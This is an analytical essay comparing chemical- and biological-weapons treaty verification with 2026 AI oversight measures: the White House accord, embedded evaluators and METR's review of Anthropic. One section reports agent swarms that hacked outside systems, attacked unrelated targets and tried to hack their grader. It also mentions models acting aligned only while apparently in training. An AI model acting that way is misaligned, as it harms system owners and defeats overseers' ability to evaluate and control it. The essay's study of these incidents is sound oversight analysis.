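Chemical companies began advising the negotiators in the 1980s, and in 1989 governments and industry met in Canberra to discuss the draft. Companies also opened working plants for trial inspections, which showed the negotiators how much inspectors needed to see. Some of the final rules closely follow industry's wishes, including an annex on confidentiality, the approximate production ranges and an exemption for plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives.

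The companies had reasons to want a treaty. Western firms had supplied chemicals and equipment that Iraq used in its chemical weapons programme, and the industry's reputation had suffered. Without a treaty, companies also faced a growing number of national export controls. From 2000, the CWC also barred its members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave companies a reason to lobby for the treaty even though it meant inspections of their own plants. Before the US Senate voted in April 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American industry group, warned that as much as $600 million a year in exports could be at risk if the United States did not join, though the association had an interest in giving a high figure.

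Compliance has been fairly cheap for most firms. The US Commerce Department has estimated that the paperwork takes an average of two and a half hours for Schedule 3 chemicals and about 12 for Schedule 2. An inspected company also pays for its staff's time and perhaps for some lost production, but the OPCW's budget covers the inspectors. Those estimates leave out the cost of a leaked trade secret, which was the companies' main worry and is much harder to estimate.

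This history supports Vaynman and Volpe's view that the chemical industry's objections were manageable, but it also suggests that negotiators made them manageable by giving companies a say early, limiting what inspectors could see and making refusal expensive. Companies that had expected to lose more from inspection than from export controls or a trade ban might still have fought the treaty.

### What members destroyed

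Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and all of it has been destroyed, according to NACWC. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and finished in 2017. The United States had nearly 28,000 tonnes and destroyed its last sarin rocket in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The treaty's original deadline was April 2007, extendable to 2012, so the United States finished 11 years after even the extended deadline. Burning or neutralising old nerve agents safely turned out to be slow and expensive, and nearby residents fought some of the plants.

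Not all of this was due to the treaty. IDSA (2021), an Indian think tank, points out that the United States had started destroying its stocks unilaterally. Much of the arsenal was also old and leaking. But the CWC provided inspectors who could confirm to each side that the other was destroying its weapons too, and it set a legal deadline that later governments had to explain if they missed it.

By 2025, 193 countries had joined. Egypt and North Korea never signed, and Israel signed but has not ratified.

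Before the pandemic, the OPCW normally carried out 241 industry inspections a year. It planned 200 a year for 2024 and 2025. After members including India (2025) pressed for a return to the old level, the OPCW (2025) budgeted for 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027. Its 2026 budget was about €83 million, of which €33 million was for verification.

That recovery is now in doubt. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW is missing a quarter of its 2026 budget, largely because the United States has not paid its full share. Its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff in November that the organisation would pause operations in December to take stock. Work to destroy banned munitions in Syria may also have to stop.

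### Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people. The OPCW verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by the following year. President Bashar al-Assad nevertheless went on using chemical weapons (Koblentz, 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*).

Some of the later attacks used sarin, which Syria had hidden or made again, and others used chlorine. The general purpose criterion made every attack illegal but gave no advance warning. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because industry uses enormous amounts of it, so no declaration or routine inspection would have shown that the Syrian air force was filling cylinders with it.

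Investigators did better after attacks had happened. In 2018 members gave the OPCW the power to name the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. Its investigators published their fifth report in January 2026, on an attack that injured 35 people at Kafr Zeita in October 2016. They found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a system of caves. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). By then Assad had been out of power for a year and a half.

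The new government has let inspectors in, and their findings show how incomplete Syria's declarations were. Since 2014 the OPCW has identified 26 gaps or inconsistencies in them, and by March 2026 it had resolved only seven. More than 100 sites may have been part of the programme. Inspections can fail even when the host government cooperates. In January 2026 a team went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that somebody had removed them in December. Syrian officials said the cylinders had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard.

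### Poisonings and the war in Ukraine

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after using a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who had made it. An assassin needs only a few grams, far less than any check on a country's chemical industry would be likely to catch.

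The war in Ukraine has produced a different kind of violation. The convention allows police to use tear gas on rioters but bans it as a method of warfare. The OPCW has repeatedly found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the battlefield. Each side accuses the other of using chemical weapons, and the United States has accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that farmers use to fumigate soil. Identifying the chemical doesn't show who released it. The OPCW's standing power to name perpetrators covers only Syria, and members would have to extend it case by case.

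### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine inspections may miss a secret weapons plant, so any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the United States has publicly accused Russia, Iran and Myanmar of breaking the treaty.

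One likely reason is that the host has time to hide evidence. Once inspectors land, it has up to 36 hours to take them to the edge of the site and up to 108 hours to let them inside. That is long enough to move documents and clean a small laboratory, although inspectors can watch vehicles leaving in the meantime and traces of nerve agent can be hard to remove. Inside, managed access allows the host to cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present.

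An invented example shows why this might deter an accuser. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a site is making nerve agent, and inspectors would find proof half the time if it were. The chance of finding proof is only 40%. If they find nothing, the accuser should still be about 67% sure that the site is making nerve agent, but the accused will tell everyone that inspectors have cleared it. The accuser may also have had to reveal how its spies found the site.

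Governments have options with fewer drawbacks than demanding an inspection. They can ask for an explanation in private, publish their own intelligence or, as Britain did after Salisbury, invite OPCW experts into their own country to collect samples for testing. They may also worry that the accused state would retaliate by demanding to inspect one of their military sites. When the United States joined, it limited this risk with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. That exception conflicts with the treaty's promise of access and makes it harder for Washington to insist that others admit inspectors.

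The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, even though none has taken place in almost 30 years. But by now, a country planning to cheat has little reason to expect one.

### A list that changes slowly

Members can change the schedules without renegotiating the treaty. A change takes effect about a year after it is proposed unless a member objects, in which case the full membership decides.

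The Novichok nerve agents were the first chemicals added to the Convention's lists since 1997. A former Soviet chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, had published their structures in 2008, but governments were reluctant to discuss them openly, partly for fear of helping others make them. Members agreed to add them in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. The OPCW found that the nerve agent used to poison Navalny that August resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not itself on the list.

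Its use was still illegal under the general purpose criterion. The lists determine what plants must declare and what inspectors look for, so a chemist who alters a molecule slightly may avoid routine checks, but the ban still applies. A longer list would catch more variants, but it would also bring more harmless research and production under the rules.

### Which features depend on the molecule

Several parts of the CWC could apply to AI. A ban can cover harmful purposes and leave the technology itself legal. Inspectors can choose sites at random, and the rules can limit what they see and whom they tell. Restricting trade with countries that don't join can give companies a reason to support the agreement.

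The routine inspections rely more heavily on chemistry. Phosgene has the same structure in every factory, so a government can list it, set a threshold in tonnes and give inspectors an instrument that detects it. Rules for AI could use training compute in place of tonnage and set stricter conditions for larger training runs, but compute measures only the size of a run. Evaluators can test a finished model for a dangerous ability such as breaking into computer networks, but the model may do poorly only because they asked the wrong questions, and its developer can train it further after they leave. An AI inspectorate would therefore need some other way to tell what a run is producing.

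In chemistry, too, identifying a substance doesn't establish who used it. A laboratory can show that a cylinder contained chlorine, but investigators needed interviews, flight data and documents to connect such cylinders with the Syrian air force.

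## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspection

Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans a whole class of weapons, but has no inspectors. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts 190 members since Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a member.

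### What the convention forbids

Members may never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention later adopted this test, known as the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), by the analyst Richard Guthrie, points out that the test covers even germs nobody has discovered yet. Members also may not have weapons or equipment designed to spread such germs or toxins in war.

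The convention lets a hospital grow anthrax bacteria to diagnose patients, and an army grow them to test vaccines and gas masks. It sets no limit on how much either may keep. A limit in kilograms would achieve little, because a country could grow a large stock from one frozen vial within weeks.

A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with it, and the Council rejected the request.

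### Why governments signed without inspections

When Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968, it acknowledged that verification was not technically possible. Many governments were willing to accept a ban without it because they saw little military value in the weapons. Germs take days to work, and the wind can carry them back to the attacker's own side. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969. The United States could threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who used them, so it thought it had little to lose if another country cheated.

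In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the negotiators assumed that the temptation to cheat was too small to need monitoring. Soviet leaders evidently valued the weapons more than this assumed.

### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s, around the time it joined the convention, its leaders approved a major expansion. They created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made drugs and vaccines. By some estimates, the whole programme employed up to about 60,000 people at its peak. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to engineer bacteria that antibiotics could not kill. One factory, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could reportedly have made 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in a wartime production run. Much of this detail comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy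 head of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States in 1992, and some of his claims are hard to check.

Alibek also said that Soviet officials believed the United States was still running a secret programme. If they did believe this, the lack of inspections hurt both sides, because the Americans had no way to prove they had stopped.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first found the Soviet account plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that interviewed victims' families and mapped where the victims had been on the likely day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died farther along the same line. In 1994 the team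 estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram of spores. No satellite could have detected a release that small, and even with dozens of deaths to investigate, it took 15 years to establish what had happened.

### Visits that stopped at the military laboratories

Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, who let their experts visit four institutes in January 1991. At one, the visitors noticed dents in a steel test chamber that looked like damage from explosions. Their hosts said workmen had made the dents with hammers. The visitors left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme, but they might not have known where to look without Pasechnik's information.

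In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak and ordered an end to offensive work. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's civilian sites first and military sites later. Western experts visited several Russian civilian plants in 1993 and 1994, and Russian experts visited sites in Britain and the United States, including some belonging to the drug company Pfizer. The three governments then failed to agree on rules for the military visits, and the visits ended. Russia has never admitted foreign inspectors to its main military biological laboratories.

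### From 21 measures to a draft protocol

In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of government experts whether verification was feasible. The group studied 21 measures, including satellite images, staff interviews, laboratory sampling and audits of plant records. It concluded in 1993 that no single measure would be enough, but that some could strengthen the treaty in combination.

Inspectors in Iraq soon showed how such a combination could work. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria, although its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents at al-Hakam, which it had described as an animal-feed factory. But it took the inspectors four years to get this admission, even with powers that the Security Council had imposed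 on a defeated country.

Negotiations on a protocol, a legally binding addition to the convention, began in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman had a complete draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. Inspectors would have visited a random selection of these sites with about two weeks' notice, and members could have requested investigations of suspicious sites and outbreaks.

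On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said no changes would make it acceptable. Many other governments wanted to continue. But the talks required consensus, so the American refusal ended them, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) explains.

### The American objections

American officials argued that the protocol would catch few cheats because a government could work at an undeclared site or clean its tanks during the two weeks' notice before a visit. In 2001, industry scientists brought together by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, also considered the planned visits too short and the teams too small, though they thought stronger inspections could work. Supporters of the protocol replied that visits would at least make cheating riskier and more expensive. In the similar dispute over test bans, officials who agreed on what instruments could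 detect still disagreed about whether that was enough.

Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concern about proprietary information. Drug companies had more to fear from sampling than chemical companies did, because a few living cells on a swab may be enough to grow a company's own strain. In the 1990s, British officials held practice inspections at pharmaceutical plants and reported that managed access had protected commercial secrets while still letting inspectors judge what a plant was for. Those plants were legitimate and their managers cooperative, so the trials are better evidence that inspections can protect commercial secrets than that they can detect a violation that a government is hiding.

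The United States also wanted to protect its biodefence work. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ factory from equipment anyone could buy, to learn whether terrorists could do the same. The CIA had also built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called both projects defensive. An inspector would have struggled to confirm that, and an attacker could learn from a detailed report on such work which defences fail. But the secrecy also gave other countries a reason to doubt American compliance.

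The last major objection was about trade. Iran and some other developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen the export controls that Western suppliers coordinate on biological equipment. The United States feared that this would make weapons easier to build.

These objections were good reasons to demand a stronger protocol, or one that better protected secrets, but weaker reasons to end the talks, since without a protocol there would be no inspections at all. American drug companies had less incentive to support inspections than chemical companies had in 1997, when the chemical companies would have lost exports if the United States had stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

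### Reports that few governments read

Since 1987, members have exchanged annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, on their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union filed these reports without mentioning its weapons programme. According to a briefing in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), the forms have changed little since 1991.

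A record 113 countries submitted reports in 2024, or about 60% of members. Participation first passed half in 2021. The number of members that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. About 65% of the countries reporting in 2025 let only other member governments see their reports.

Governments make little use of each other's reports. At a UN workshop in 2024, about 60 of the officials responsible for their countries' reports answered a survey. Only 7% said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, and 29% said they never did. Nobody has the job of checking or even summarising the reports. The convention's support unit has about four staff, who collect the reports and train officials to fill them in. *BWC confidence building measures*, a study of the reporting system, finds that it has done little to increase confidence in compliance.

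### The working group in 2026

In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, which put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. The group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. By late August 2026, members had agreed at least provisionally on 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A deal may be further off than that figure suggests, because the remaining text covers the hardest questions and a government can withdraw its consent to any part until everyone accepts the whole.

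A successful report would recommend a scientific advisory body, a system for helping poorer members and another working group, which would discuss verification after the review conference in 2027. It would not create inspections. Members disagree about whether the new group should consider legally binding measures, and the United States raised questions about this in August. The United States has also proposed that verification cover only the ban and the duty to destroy weapons. Other members want it to cover the treaty's promise of peaceful cooperation too, which revives the old argument about export controls. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also lists controls on transfers among the most contested issues. The current working group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026.

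The consensus rule still gives every member a veto. Since 2022, Russia has prevented the annual meetings from discussing anything of substance because of a dispute over how observers may take part.

### President Trump's AI proposal

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust." This was a surprise because the United States had opposed formal verification since 2001. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

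Little has come of it. In October 2025 the United States (2025) invited other countries to help develop "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" but did not describe them. It submitted no working paper to the December meetings in Geneva but held a lunchtime event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help countries fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a veteran observer of the convention, notes that DiNanno mentioned verification again only in his final paragraph, and did not link it to AI.

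AI could still be useful. It could read every annual report in every language, which governments evidently don't do, and compare the reports with scientific papers and trade records. But it would also raise false alarms. Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories and five are working on weapons. A system that flagged 90% of the weapons laboratories and only 1% of the others would flag about 104, of which four or five would be working on weapons. Somebody would then have to visit them to find out which, and the convention gives nobody the right to do so. Fluegel reports that experts disagree about how much AI could help, but that none expects it to solve the verification problem alone, and thinks the proposal is more valuable as a sign of American interest, which other members could use to get support for smaller improvements.

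### Did the ban do any good?

Wasil and colleagues argue that the lack of verification undermined the convention. But CBW Events argues that the convention played a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread over the past half-century, as many people had feared they would.

Some evidence supports the second view. No government now openly claims a right to biological weapons. The convention requires members to prohibit them at home, and Britain and the United States, among others, have made developing them a crime. A secret programme also cannot hold public training exercises or openly deploy units, which probably makes the weapons harder to use in war. When Pasechnik defected, the convention gave Britain and the United States grounds to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking a promise, and Yeltsin later officially ended the offensive work.

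The convention did not stop the Soviet Union from expanding its programme, and South Africa ran a smaller one in the 1980s while it was a member. Other countries may have stayed away from biological weapons because they were unreliable, or because nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. The United States had given up its own biological weapons before the treaty existed, so the convention did not cause that decision, though it probably made it harder to reverse. In 2025, the United States expressed concern that some countries were still pursuing biological weapons. The convention probably discouraged governments that were only mildly interested in the weapons, but it did little to stop those that badly wanted them.

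### Where AI resembles biology

Vaynman and Volpe argue that civilian and military biotechnology are hard to tell apart partly because the agents are microscopic. They also expect deception to be easier when a country can switch quickly from civilian to military work. Finished AI models pose a similar problem, because a small team can adapt an openly available one on rented computers. A team looking for software flaws to fix does much the same work as one looking for flaws to exploit, so an inspector would struggle to tell them apart, as in a biodefence laboratory.

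Small teams with ordinary equipment do not always succeed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s failed. The FBI concluded that an expert at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. If AI gives amateurs some of that expertise, the convention's reliance on national laws and good intentions will become riskier. The working group's chairman told members in August 2026 that AI had recently designed viruses never seen in nature.

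Training the most capable models is much less like biology, because it needs large chip clusters that inspectors could find. Finished models are harder to control. A company can watch how customers use a model on its own servers, but it can't watch how people use a copy someone has taken. Rules for copied models would depend mainly on national laws and on investigations after something has gone wrong, as the BWC does.

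## The 2026 White House accord and outside evaluators inside AI companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for outside auditors but does not limit what the companies may build. This is nearly the reverse of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans weapons but has no formal verification system. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and he signed an executive order the same day directing federal agencies to use the term.

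### The Hugging Face incident and Amodei's three steps

During the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. The worst case, known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, involved a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed and tried to hack the system that graded them.

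Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also worried that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

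Amodei's answer was pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators from outside, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
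3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. He argues that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

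His plan puts inspectors in place before there is a limit for them to check. The seismologists who prepared to monitor a nuclear test ban worked in the same order, which lets negotiators learn what can be measured before they decide what to limit. However, the first company to admit evaluators bears the burden alone for as long as its rivals refuse.

### Four layers of control

The accord's signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Amodei. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

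1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

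Large companies have their accounts audited in much the same way, but accounting standards set out what a financial auditor should check, and the law punishes false accounts. The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino's description of it mentions no threshold for what counts as a frontier model, no test of an auditor's independence and no list of what the auditor may see. A company could hire a consultant for a week, hand over a summary and plausibly claim it had kept its promise.

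The accord's closest provision to a prohibition asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways". Companies remain free to train and sell models of any capability.

The reports also go to the company's own board. Under the missile treaties, inspectors worked for the rival government, and OPCW and IAEA inspectors work for international bodies. None of the accord's four layers requires a company to show its auditor's findings to competitors, the government or the public, so the accord could improve a company's safety without giving rivals any reason to trust that company.

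### The case for a voluntary accord and the case against

The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it "morally binding". He told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that his adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

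Speed is the best argument for this approach. The companies signed within five weeks of a published investigation of the Hugging Face incident, whereas legislators might have taken years. A short text is also easy to revise as auditors learn what works, and the accord allows its measures to be turned into law. The White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

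The informal understandings in Lamberth and Scharre's history of arms control also offer some support, but fear of retaliation usually kept those in force. If one AI company skips its audits, the others can retaliate only by skipping theirs, which would hardly deter it.

Critics object that the accord leaves the companies to judge themselves. Basu says it makes industry self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people doing some of the work of the first two layers, and the problem was how managers responded to their findings. An independent board committee might help if its members are willing to delay a profitable product.

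The companies are under enormous commercial pressure, though they don't always give in to it. In the same week, a leaked prospectus showed Anthropic seeking a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could make safety decisions with confidence. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

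### How an embedded evaluator works

An ordinary outside tester tests what a finished model can do. An embedded evaluator can also see how the company trains its models, read internal data and talk to staff. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess the training process as well as the finished model.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic began giving this kind of access to a team from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. The team has six members, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). They have company computers, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can remove confidential details from their risk analysis but cannot veto its publication.

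Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Under a form of managed access, evaluators are supposed to see this material and give the public reasoned conclusions about it. Anthropic adds that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and need enough expertise to recognise when a test is misleading. For instance, a model may behave as its developers want only while it appears to be in training.

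Amodei cites banking as a precedent. In the United States, government examiners work inside the largest banks and have legal authority to see the books and order changes. METR has no such powers, and Anthropic could withdraw its invitation. Even with legal powers, Federal Reserve supervisors who had found serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank did not make the bank fix them before it collapsed in March 2023.

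### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's largest published study of Anthropic so far began on 12 August, two months before the company announced the new arrangement, and ended on 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that they also saw forecasts for a future model. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

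METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would put the pace without AI at about 1.2 times the earlier rate. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

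The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Possible reasons are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

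An agreement on pacing would need a measurement of this kind. If one had capped a company's progress at twice its earlier rate, an estimate of 1.9 with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 could not have shown whether Anthropic had broken the rule. American officials had a similar problem with Soviet nuclear tests near the 150-kiloton limit, but they could calibrate their instruments on explosions of known size, while AI capability has no agreed unit to calibrate against.

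METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up factor of 1.97. The public sentence was literally accurate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a factor well short of two.

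METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, so it is unclear whether METR's criticism influenced the decision.

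An earlier review shows more clearly what an outside reader can contribute. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. The report relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

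### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by warning that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic said it removed the confidential details because they could help rival developers move faster.

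The missing material included estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, details of what might slow its research down, and forecasts. Data showing how quickly a company is advancing may also show competitors how to do the same, which is a commercial version of the trade-off between transparency and security. Anthropic's reason is therefore believable, but outsiders cannot check whether the company removed more than it needed to.

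The chemical inspectors' method of reporting only whether a banned substance is present would not help much here. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine them. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment on a hard scientific question as well as its honesty.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued against this kind of reliance six weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' statements about safety are too vague to verify, so evaluators should focus on producing concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outside scientists could then draw their own conclusions and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra also wants competitors to learn from each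 other's published safety methods, since such details are hard to share privately.

Cotra and Anthropic may partly agree, since a company could publish how it monitors its models while hiding how it makes them more capable. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident came much closer to Cotra's standard. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the events about as well as its authors can. Embedded evaluators may therefore serve the public better when they investigate an accident than when they measure how fast a company is advancing, and a pacing agreement would depend on those measurements.

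Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety work and improving capability, before METR had reached any conclusion. An agreement that obliged companies to spend a minimum share of their computing on safety would need that check. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

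Someone with legal authority could read the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the study but suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report. That would keep the company's secrets from competitors, as long as nobody in Congress leaked them, and make the public less dependent on one small nonprofit.

### Duties that already have legal force

Several laws already require parts of what is voluntary under the accord. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the laws of California and New York. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the first state law to require outside audits. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026) explains the European Union's powers under its AI Act.

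| Law | Main duties or powers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. | January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers. | August 2026 (these powers) |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. | January 2027 |
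| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent auditors examine large frontier developers every year. | January 2027; audits from 2028 |

The penalties differ greatly. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of their revenue. The EU can fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that could be €600 million.

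European officials may soon apply these powers to the summer's hacking incidents. On 4 December, Reuters (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers the testing involved.

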